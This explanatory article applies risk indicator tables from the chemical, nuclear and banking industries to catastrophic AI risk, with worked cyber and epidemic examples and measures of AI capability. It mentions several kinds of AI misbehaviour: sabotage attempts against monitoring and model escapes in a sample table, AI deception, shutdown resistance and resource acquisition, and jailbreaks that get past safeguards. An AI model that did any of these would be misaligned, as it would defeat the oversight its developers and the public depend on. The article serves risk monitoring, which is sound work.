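# Indicator tables for tracking catastrophic AI risk: leading and lagging indicators, thresholds and deployment decisions

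## What an indicator table is and where the method comes from

An indicator table is a regularly updated list of risk measures, each with a reading, a trend, a threshold and a planned response. Chemical plants and nuclear regulators have kept such tables for decades. A table for artificial intelligence tracks signs that AI might cause, or has begun to cause, a catastrophe such as a crippling cyberattack, a weapon killing thousands of people, or operators losing the ability to stop an AI system. AI developers can use the table to decide whether to release a model, governments to decide whether to intervene, and outside researchers to check on both.

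In AI policy the idea goes back at least to 2023, when participants in the first Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) drew up a list of questions for the field. Under the ninth question, on catastrophic risks and present harms, they called for "clear warning signs and thresholds in advance" for computing power, demonstrations of dangerous abilities, job losses, lawsuits, expert testimony, and the spread of fake content, impersonation and cyberattacks. They also asked who should watch for the signs of each risk, and who decides whether the risk is worth taking. They worried about the "boiling frog", a danger that grows so gradually that people react only once it is dire. The participants openly disagreed about how likely and how severe the catastrophes were, which is part of the case for a table, because people who disagree about the odds can still agree beforehand on what observation would change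 their plans.

The SCAI list has subjects but no numbers, and a working table needs to be more specific. The example below uses an imaginary developer and invented figures. "Agents" are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

| Measure | Reading | Trend since last quarter | Threshold | Action when crossed | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated company networks that the model breaks into unaided | 3 of 10 | Up from 1 | 5 of 10 | Hold back general release until outside testers have checked the misuse filters | Head of model testing |
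| Planted sabotage attempts that monitoring catches | 92% | Down from 96% | Below 90% | Stop agents from changing internal code without human approval | Head of monitoring |
| Serious safety alerts that staff review within a day | 97% | Flat | Below 95% | Run fewer agents until the reviewers catch up | Head of operations |
| Escapes by a model from its test environment | 1 | Up from 0 | 1 | Halt the tests concerned and investigate | Head of security |
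| Serious attacks traced to customers' use of the model | 0 | Flat | 1 | Restrict access and inform the government | Head of misuse response |

Each row of the table has an owner, who is responsible for its reading and for raising the alarm. A reader looks first for crossed thresholds. Here only the count of escapes has reached its threshold, so the head of security must investigate now. The reader then looks at trends. The model broke into two more networks than it did a quarter ago, and another rise of that size would bring the count to its threshold, so the developer has perhaps three months to get its misuse filters ready. For monitoring and alert reviews, the threshold is a minimum, and monitoring has fallen four points to two points above it. The zero for customer attacks is hard to interpret because the safeguards may be working, nobody may have tried yet, or the developer may have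 missed an attempt.

### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator is a measure that changes before the harm it concerns, such as a test score for a dangerous ability. A lagging indicator measures what has already happened, such as a count of incidents. In the specimen, the network score is a leading indicator and the count of customer attacks is a lagging one. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) warns that leading indicators give managers a chance to deal with a problem early, but that neither leading nor lagging indicators predict the future.

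The escape row can be classed as leading or lagging only once the harm is specified. An escape is a recorded event that comes after the training that made it possible, so it lags that training, but it may hurt nobody. If the harm is a model that no one can shut down, an escape from a test environment is an early warning of that harm, and the same count is a leading indicator.

Researchers are having a version of this disagreement now. In March 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed metrics for how far AI has taken over AI research, which a later section describes. They include scores on tests of research skill, such as replicating a machine-learning paper or picking which idea to try next, and the paper calls these scores leading indicators of AI's potential to do the research. Seven months later, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated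 AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) described the same scores, along with staff surveys and gains in computing efficiency, as "lagging proxies" for how much AI has automated research.

Much of the difference depends on which event the indicators are measured against. A model generally has to be able to replicate a paper before a laboratory will rely on it to do so, so the test score is a leading indicator of that reliance. Staff surveys lag because they can only measure use that has already begun. Chan and colleagues therefore seem to have the stronger case on the tests. However, Bodkin and colleagues point out that laboratories use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a score that the public first sees at release may arrive after the model has started doing research.

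Bodkin and colleagues have a more serious complaint, which applies whatever the scores are called: the proposal doesn't say what value of such a metric would indicate excessive risk. Chan and colleagues themselves accept that benchmark scores used as leading indicators can show that automation is getting closer, but not how far away it is.

### Texas City and the chemical industry

The best-developed version of the method comes from process safety, the branch of engineering that tries to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases at plants that handle dangerous substances. It differs from personal safety, which deals with falls, trips and vehicle accidents. One disaster did more than any other to make companies measure the two separately.

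On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for over three hours without drawing any off, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The tower overfilled, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapour ignited. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board spent two years investigating the causes, and much of its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) is about bad measurement.

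BP managed the site by its injury rate. In July 2004 the refinery's managers told a visiting BP executive that the rate was the "best ever". But losses of containment, meaning escapes of material from pipes and vessels, rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. That figure was, in CSB's words, "tracked but not managed". The share of process safety tasks that staff closed on time fell from 95% to 79% over the same two years. The refinery's process safety manager said the decline began in 2003, when BP dropped the measure from its bonus formula. The refinery's 2005 business plan warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". BP's senior executives had considered stepping in further at Texas City but did not, because the injury rate had improved.

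In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, Hopkins (2009) argues that BP's indicator failed because it tracked the wrong hazard, and rejects the common reading that BP relied on lagging indicators when it needed leading ones. The injury rate at Texas City was a third of the industry average, but most injuries come from hazards that have little to do with the contents of the pipes. A leading indicator of falls and trips would have failed too. Hopkins notes that no airline would use its staff injury rate to judge how safely it flies. The count of lost containment was also a lagging indicator, and it had been getting worse for two years. An AI developer with a table full of up-to-date leading indicators could repeat BP's mistake if, for instance, it tracked how often a chatbot gives offensive answers and treated a fall as reassurance about biological weapons.

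Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had by then published a method for choosing better measures in *Developing process safety indicators* (HSG254, 2006). Managers first list the accidents they fear and the control systems that are supposed to prevent them. For each important system, they write down what success means and set a lagging indicator that shows whether they are achieving it. They then identify the steps that must go right for the system to work and set leading indicators for those steps. For a maintenance programme, success might mean that no safety-critical equipment breaks down from wear. The lagging indicator would be the number of such breakdowns, and a leading indicator would be the percentage of that equipment that staff inspect on schedule.

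HSE calls the pairing "dual assurance", and it is most useful when the two measures conflict. If every inspection happens on time and equipment still wears out in service, the inspection programme is probably ineffective. HSE also gives some management rules that apply to AI with little change. The management team, rather than the person responsible for the activity, sets the point at which a reading needs the team's attention. The results should fit on a single sheet. There should be only a few indicators, because busy managers lose interest in a long list.

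HSE uses the labels "leading" and "lagging" inconsistently, as Hopkins shows with the example of safety alarms. A plant can count the alarm tests that staff complete on schedule, the alarms that fail when tested, and the alarms that fail in real use. A failure during a test is a leading indicator under HSE's formal definition, because a routine check found it, but a lagging one under HSE's distinction between inputs and outcomes, because the alarm was already broken. Hopkins concludes that the label matters little as long as the measure shows whether a control works. He would count failures in real use unless they are too rare to give a meaningful rate, and then go back only as far as needed to find earlier events that are frequent enough.

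The frequency of events was also the weak point of the American standard. After Texas City, CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), an industry body, and the United Steelworkers union to jointly write a standard for process safety indicators. The union walked out in August 2009 over the balance of votes between management and everyone else, and API published the result in April 2010 as Recommended Practice 754. It arranges indicators in four tiers, from accidents with clearly defined consequences at Tier 1 to early signs of weakness at Tier 4.

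The CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, which records the board's verdicts of 2012 and 2013, welcomes the tiers and then lists nine shortcomings. One is that a single site has too few Tier 1 and 2 events for their rate to be informative, although companies calculate it in a standard way, per hour worked, so outsiders can compare sites. Another is that Tier 3 and 4 measures, which can be informative about a single site, lack standard definitions and so can't be compared between sites. Both problems are more severe in AI, where grave incidents are rare and each developer defines its internal safety measures in its own way.

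### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses something closer to a complete indicator table, one that also specifies the response. Under its Reactor Oversight Process, which began in 2000, power plants compile their own performance indicators and report them every quarter, and the NRC validates them. The system had 17 indicators when the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, described it, including the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation.

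Each indicator has a colour, and NRC guidance ties the colours to bands of response:

- Green calls for nothing beyond routine oversight.
- White may bring increased oversight.
- Yellow requires specific action by the regulator.
- Red means an unacceptable loss of safety margin.

A chart called the Action Matrix then combines the colours with inspection results to determine what the NRC does next. Its five columns range from leaving matters to the plant's owner to "Unacceptable Performance". One White indicator is enough to trigger an extra inspection. The NRC says it sets these responses in advance to make its decisions objective, predictable and transparent.

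According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*, the NRC set the threshold between Green and White from past performance, at a level that 95% of reactors were already beating, and set the higher thresholds largely by estimated risk. A White reading therefore means that a plant is performing unusually badly compared with other reactors, and only readings above White indicate much about danger. For some indicators, the NRC set no higher thresholds because it could not connect the measure to risk data. Leaving out such thresholds is worth doing in AI too, because many AI measures have no known relation to the probability of a catastrophe, and an invented threshold would look as well-founded as a real one.

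NRC staff began a review of the indicators after a presidential order of May 2025, so the number of indicators, now 17, may change. In March 2026 the commission voted for a leaner programme. Together with other recent and proposed changes, this cuts routine inspection hours by 38%. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* cites the industry's improved performance as one reason. The cut may well be sound, because the nuclear indicators are much more closely tied to the hazard than BP's injury rate was. But good readings can lead to fewer of the checks that would show whether the readings are still right.

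### Banks and intelligence agencies

Some of the vocabulary comes from banking, chiefly "key risk indicator", which means a measurable proxy for the size of a risk. US bank regulators also expect banks to document the statistical models they rely on, and to log and fix problems that arise in use. Bodkin and colleagues report that when the regulators revised their guidance on this in 2026, they excluded generative AI and AI agents, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving".

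Intelligence agencies use a practice called indications and warning to detect an attack or other major threat while it is still being prepared. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies this practice to AI systems that escape their operators' control. It also adopts the practice's distinction between indicators and indications, which other fields tend to blur. An indicator is a sign that would matter if it appeared, and an indication is documented evidence that it has appeared. In the specimen table, "escapes by a model from its test environment" is an indicator, and the "1" beside it records an indication. Separating the two lets analysts list the signs before there is anything to report, and makes it harder to change the list later to fit the news.

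Tkeshelashvili and colleagues name seven indicators, among them deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and they find indications of all seven. They also say that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist. Both statements can be true if the signs have appeared, many of them in laboratory experiments, but loss of control has not occurred. Nobody has yet seen such a sign followed by loss of control, so it is unclear how well the signs predict it. The proposal also includes a scale of overall warning levels, which is discussed again in the section on combining rows.

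### What does not carry over to AI

A refinery's hazard is roughly constant, but the condition of its valves, alarms and crew changes. HSE's leading indicators are therefore checks on safeguards, which HSE expects to deteriorate unless someone looks after them. In AI the hazard itself grows, because new models can do things that old ones could not. An AI table therefore needs risk indicators, which track the size of the danger, as well as control indicators, which track the strength of the safeguards. Older industries offer much less help with risk indicators.

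The NRC also had years of records from a whole fleet of reactors, so it could place its Green line at a level that 95% of them met. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and none has a record of catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. Most thresholds in an AI table will therefore have to rest on argument and expert judgement.

The technology also changes between one reading and the next. HSE recommends reviewing the full set of indicators every few years, and counts a new plant design or a new high-risk process as a reason to change them. By that standard, every major AI release would qualify. Better models can make the tests themselves obsolete. Chan and colleagues cite Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that reached the top of all the company's cybersecurity tests. Those tests could no longer measure improvement, so a flat trend in a row based on them would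 reflect only the tests' upper limit.

The hardest difference to deal with is that the worst outcome may happen only once. When leading indicators look bad but the matching lagging indicator looks fine, HSE advises managers that the leading indicators are probably too far removed from the control that matters. This is sensible where failures are common enough to count. For an AI catastrophe, the lagging count stays at zero until the catastrophe happens, so a manager who followed the advice would keep explaining away the bad readings. Hopkins's remedy is to count smaller, more frequent events that come earlier in the same chain, which for AI means near misses and contained incidents. These smaller events must share causes with the large one. BP had plenty of injury data, but the falls and trips it recorded had no bearing on the risk of overfilling a tower.

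## Deriving the rows from a harm scenario

BP's managers watched an injury rate that had little to do with how a refinery blows up. An AI developer can avoid the same mistake by writing down how a catastrophe would happen, step by step, and taking its measures from the steps. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, set out a way to do this. Most of them work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI developers manage risk. Their procedure comes down to five tasks:

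1. State a risk tolerance, meaning a probability of a given harm over a given time that the developer undertakes not to exceed.
2. Write the harm as a scenario, a chain of steps that leads from a model's abilities to people getting hurt.
3. Estimate how likely each step is.
4. Choose a risk indicator, such as a test score, for the steps that AI affects.
5. Pair it with a control indicator for the safeguard that is meant to block those steps.

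### Which harms deserve a scenario

A developer can't write a scenario for every harm, so it needs a way to rank harms. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* ranks 24 kinds of AI risk using a survey of 272 experts. The experts expected the most severe harm over five years from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and false information. For 18 of the 24 risks, they put the probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 10% or more if organisations carried on as they were.

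The ranking is more useful than the percentages. The survey counted more than a million deaths as a catastrophe, but also $100 billion in damage, which is a far lower threshold, and the collapse of democratic norms, which is hard to measure. The percentages are also averages, which a few very high answers can pull up. Three quarters of the items on the list are above 10%, so the percentages don't help much in choosing between them.

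Some of the top five don't make good scenarios either. Competition between developers does harm indirectly, by making steps in other scenarios more likely, for instance when developers rush the tests before a release. It therefore belongs in the estimates for those scenarios. Weapons and cyberattacks are easier to work with because they have an attacker, a target and a recognisable end point.

A list that experts drew up in advance will also have gaps. Campos and colleagues want developers to let testers explore each new model without a fixed list of dangers. Such testing might find, in their example, that a model able to read very long documents could help with a biological weapon by using material the user supplies, even if it learned nothing dangerous in training. A table based only on what models learn in training would have no row for this danger.

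### Who sets the tolerance

Campos and colleagues prefer to express risk tolerance in numbers, such as the yearly probability of a given amount of damage. When severity is hard to quantify, they accept the probability of a described event. Their example is a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

Aviation has a far stricter standard. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Aircraft engineers can show that a design meets this limit by combining the failure rates of parts they have tested separately. AI developers have no comparable rates for the steps of a catastrophe, so they could adopt the aviation figure but could not show that they had met it.

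The aviation figure comes from a regulator. Campos and colleagues argue that a regulator should also set the AI tolerance, through a democratically legitimate process, because it represents the risk that society accepts. When they wrote in February 2025, no AI developer had stated a tolerance in this form. Every developer still accepted some level of risk when it chose its safeguards, but outsiders could not tell what that level was. The experts in MIT's survey thought that AI users and the public were the most vulnerable to AI's risks, while developers and governments were the most responsible for dealing with them. A developer that sets its own tolerance is therefore deciding largely on behalf of other people.

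Developers' separate risk tolerances also add up. If five developers each allow themselves a 0.5% yearly chance of causing the same catastrophe, the total chance is close to 2.5%, and none of them is responsible for that total. A regulator could divide a single tolerance among them. Until that happens, Campos and colleagues want developers to publish their own tolerances, consult the public about them, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

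### From steps to indicators

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, starts each scenario with a hazard, an event and a consequence. For weapons of mass destruction, the hazard is a model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. These entries are too coarse to measure, but they separate what a model can do from the harm that might follow.

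*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks the chain down further, into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack. It first estimates these numbers for a world with little or no AI, as a baseline, and then estimates how much AI changes each one.

Suppose 20 criminal groups each attempt a certain cyberattack once a year. The attack has four steps, and a group that reaches them succeeds 50%, 50%, 20% and 10% of the time. Multiplying these gives a 0.5% chance per attempt, or about one successful attack every ten years. If AI raises the 10% step to 30%, successful attacks become three times as frequent. If AI instead raises one of the 50% steps to 100%, they only double. The best risk indicator is therefore usually a test of the skill that the hardest step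 requires, if AI can supply that skill. AI could also make the attack easy enough that 100 groups try it. Tests of the steps wouldn't detect this increase, so the number of attackers may need its own row.

The next step is to connect the test score to the probability. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a method in which researchers show cybersecurity experts a series of increasingly difficult tasks that a model can solve, and ask how likely attackers with that model would be to complete a particular step. Campos and colleagues suggest instead asking which task a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company rose by ten percentage points. A test built from such tasks has a real-world meaning from the start, unlike ordinary benchmarks.

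The answers are still opinions, and the field is young. After a workshop with 22 specialists, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that there is no consensus on the best way to model AI risk, even though the European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" methods. They consider test scores good evidence that a model has an ability but poor evidence of how likely anyone is to do harm with it. They also expect the baseline to become harder to estimate because, as attackers work AI into their operations in ways that outsiders can't see, there will be fewer attacks that investigators can confidently say involved no AI.

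### How the three numbers constrain each other

The scenario connects the tolerance, the risk reading and the strength of the safeguards, so fixing any two of them determines the third. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, needs a specified level of security against theft of the model to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in damage below 1%. If the model scored higher, the developer would need stronger security or a looser tolerance.

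In practice developers have few safeguards against the worst harms, so safeguard strength is more or less fixed, but they can still choose how capable a model to build. Campos and colleagues say that if a developer can't make its safeguards as strong as its model requires, it must pause development until it can. They concede that numerical links like the one in their example are hard to establish with current methods.

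### A worked example: an epidemic

A simplified, illustrative scenario for a deliberate epidemic might give the following rows. A real version would have many more steps.

| Step | What AI could change | Risk indicator | Control indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone decides to try | More people may think it feasible | Attempts to get such help from AI models | Share of these attempts that the developer detects |
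| They get expert advice | A model could replace the expert | Score on a virology test | Effort needed to defeat the model's safeguards |
| They obtain materials | A model could help them plan | Score on a test of such planning | Share of suppliers that screen orders |
| They do the laboratory work | A model could guide a beginner | Success rate of novices in laboratory trials | Effort needed to defeat the model's safeguards |
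| The disease spreads | Little | None | Speed of detection by health agencies |

For the advice step, published estimates link a test score to the final harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3% per year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which poses troubleshooting questions about laboratory experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

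Now suppose that a regulator sets the tolerance at 0.5% per year, a figure invented for this example. A simple version of the three-way relation is:

risk = baseline + added risk × (1 − share of the added risk that safeguards remove)

The baseline risk is 0.3%, and the model adds 1.2 percentage points before safeguards. The tolerance is 0.5%, which leaves room for only 0.2 points, so the safeguards have to remove five sixths of the added risk. If they can remove only half, releasing the model would bring the total risk to 0.9% and breach the tolerance. Either the developer holds back any model that would add more than 0.4 points before safeguards, or the regulator accepts a risk of 0.9%.

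The experts also estimated the yearly risk if AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. Their median estimate was 1.25%, falling to 0.4% with a package of safeguards. That reduction removes about nine tenths of the increase over the baseline, which would exceed the required five sixths if the same proportion held for the virology test, though the experts weren't asked whether it would. The package included protection against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer forbidden requests), which an AI developer can work on. But it also included a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic genetic material screen their customers and orders, which only governments can impose. A developer would therefore overstate the effect of its own filters if it credited them with the whole reduction.

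Subtracting one median from another can also mislead, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. The 0.3% is a forecast for 2028 and may already include some help from AI, unlike the baseline that Murray and colleagues recommend.

Most participants expected AI to match the top team of virologists on the test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey and before the institute published its results. A row based on the study would therefore have already been past its threshold, giving no lead time. By the experts' estimates, the yearly risk without further safeguards was then five times the baseline.

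### When a test score and the laboratory disagree

That conclusion depends on whether a model that does well on the test would also help an untrained person in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomised trial. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked in a laboratory on tasks that model the process of building a virus. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading AI models of the time with their safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core set of tasks, a difference well within chance.

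On-screen studies from the same period suggest the opposite. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of biology problems. Novices with AI also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that the experts attempted. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reported that non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reported that o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

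Part of the gap arises before any laboratory work starts. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices who had models to help them, so the novices were not getting the models' full ability. Experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant facts, whereas a beginner has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and recognise a bad answer. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

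The laboratory work accounts for the rest. Text is a poor way to teach manual skills, and people who fail the hardest task in a sequence fail the whole sequence, however well they do the others. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, but this didn't improve the overall result because so few people in either group completed the harder tasks.

Researchers disagree about how much of this will last. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. The 2026 models they tried gave more accurate advice. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, better models will remove that part, but a lack of manual skill might persist. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge”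 Barrier*, doubt that even the need for manual skill offers much protection, because they think the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Both pieces come from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the first jointly with the research institute RAND.

The trial's limits also matter when entering it in a table. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. AI may therefore have slightly reduced success or more than doubled it, but a fourfold effect like the one on screen is unlikely. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages monitored. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, so the trial did not test whether AI would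 help someone obtain them.

The trial's most important limitation is that it cannot measure models that did not exist when it ran. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate, since models, the tools built around them and people's skill in using them are all changing. The UK AI Security Institute has reported, without giving figures, that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link for growing cells. A row based on their trial should therefore show which models the participants used, and its reading should be treated as out of date once much stronger models are available.

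For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict this result. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would succeed, about five times the true figure. Forecasters had underestimated how quickly AI would progress on the test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory. Once they knew the outcome, their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

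The same forecasters also estimated the outbreak risk if a repeat of the trial had a different result. If 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate was 0.7%. The trial itself could therefore serve as a risk indicator, one much closer to the harm than a test score is. In the example above, the tolerance is 0.5% and safeguards remove half of the added risk, so the highest risk allowed before safeguards is 0.7%. A trial result of 25% against 5% would therefore be the danger level.

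The drawback of a laboratory trial is that it is slow. The trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared the following February, while a developer can run a written test on a new model before releasing it. It makes sense to keep both rows and let a high test score trigger a new laboratory trial. Until that trial's results are available, the developer should assume that the test score might reflect a real risk.

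### What makes a good control indicator

A control indicator should measure how hard a safeguard is to defeat. The number of filters and the size of the safety team measure only effort, and both can grow while the safeguard gets weaker. Campos and colleagues suggest, among other things, counting how many of a model's conversations each month involve a successful jailbreak. This count is based on real attacks, but it includes only those the developer notices, so it might rise because detection has improved.

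A better measure is the time that experts at the UK AI Security Institute need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. The institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. Its experts took ten minutes to defeat the older system and more than seven hours to defeat the newer one, roughly 40 times as long. Because the experts attack the whole system, the result captures the combined effect of all its safeguards in a single number, which is what Campos and colleagues want from a control indicator.

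The institute still got past the safeguards of every system it had tested, and the improvement was uneven. Simple, widely known jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, and most were easier to jailbreak on subjects other than biology. Models whose weights anyone can download were especially hard to protect, because users can cheaply remove the training that makes them refuse. More capable models were not noticeably better defended. A row that showed only the seven hours would therefore describe the best-protected case. An attacker can choose among all the available models, so the important reading for a government's table is the weakest protection on any model capable enough to help. A developer's own table needs a separate reading for each model and each kind of misuse.

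The reading can also become outdated quickly. The ten-minute result was so low because the experts could use a weakness that was already public. If someone published the jailbreak that took seven hours to develop, the next attacker might need only minutes, and the developer would have to fix the flaw and repeat the test.

For the three-way relation, hours of expert effort must also be converted into a share of risk removed. A beginner would probably take far longer than the institute's experts, and might then get advice that is wrong or too hard to follow. Experts could estimate the conversion by judging how many would-be attackers a seven-hour barrier would stop, just as they estimate what a test score means. Campos and colleagues recommend that developers keep a register that lists each risk before and after safeguards, and the control reading required at each level of the risk indicator.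 Without an estimate of the conversion, a developer would have to leave the figure for risk after safeguards blank.

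## Measures of general capability: task length, capability indexes and pretraining loss

A virology test covers one step of one scenario. An indicator table also needs a measure of a model's overall capability, because general ability makes many steps more likely to succeed, including steps in scenarios that nobody has written down. A general measure can't show how dangerous a model is, but a sharp rise in one is a good reason to run the slower, more specific tests early. Developers and outside researchers mainly measure the length of task a model can complete, its position on an index built from many benchmarks, and how well it predicts text.

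### Task length

METR measures a model's time horizon, meaning the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. The model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t)))

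Here t is the time a task takes a person, β is how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the task length at which that chance is 50%.

If a model has a horizon of four hours, β is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the model would succeed at 73% of two-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 27% of eight-hour tasks. The same curve gives a horizon of about an hour and a half at 80% success and about 18 hours at 10% success.

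The success rate to use depends on the harm. A criminal who can cheaply have a model attempt a break-in a hundred times needs only one success, so the 10% horizon, or an even lower one, is relevant. A model that tries to sabotage its developer's monitoring may get caught the first time it fails, so the 80% horizon, or a higher one, matters more. The headline figure is usually the 50% horizon, which is the easiest to estimate but may not suit either case.

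In January 2026 David Rein, a METR researcher, discussed what such figures mean in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), using the example of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The horizon measures how long a person would need for the tasks, and the model may finish them much sooner. Most of METR's tasks are software problems with a checkable answer, so the figure does not mean that the model can do half of everything people do in five hours. Long tasks also tend to require more specialised knowledge than short ones, so a rising horizon partly reflects expertise.

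METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, a 3.3-fold increase each year. The early 2026 analysis *METR Time Horizons* reports that in METR's updated data it doubled about every three and a half months among recent models, or roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes would grow to 48 hours, more than a working week, in a year. METR would then need tasks that take people weeks, because it can't estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50% if the model succeeds at nearly every task in the set. Paying skilled people to do such long tasks is slow and expensive, so the measure becomes harder to maintain as models improve.

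### Capability indexes

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does without human timings. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, builds it with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematical ability:

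chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

In this formula θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. This is essentially METR's curve, except that METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes people, while Epoch has to estimate it from the models' results.

The ECI applies the idea to whole benchmarks. If one model has been tested only on an easy benchmark and another only on a hard one, their scores can't be compared directly. But if a dozen other models have been tested on both, their results show how much harder the second benchmark is. With enough overlaps, Epoch can place models from different years on one scale, even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

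The scale has no natural zero or unit, so scores have meaning only relative to reference points such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), at 130, and GPT-5 (2025), at 150. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. That is 24 points above GPT-5, a larger gap than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A year earlier, Epoch AI had put Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a plausible range of 151.5 to 158.4. The record therefore rose by about 20 points in a year, somewhat more than Epoch's published trend of 16.6 points a year. However, Epoch changed the statistical model behind the index in the same month as the new record, so the two scores may not be strictly comparable.

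Epoch also found an earlier acceleration in the index, with the best score growing almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizon, measured on a logarithmic scale, sped up by 40% in October 2024, Epoch found. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They also roughly coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success.

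Both measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Software can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes them natural targets for reinforcement learning. Epoch built another index from WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and found no acceleration, although the data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared. Anyone using the index in a table that tracks the risk of a biological attack or mass manipulation shouldn't assume that ability in those areas has risen as fast.

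A high index score doesn't mean that a model can do a job. On 17 November 2026 Epoch AI published a trial of six models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top the index.

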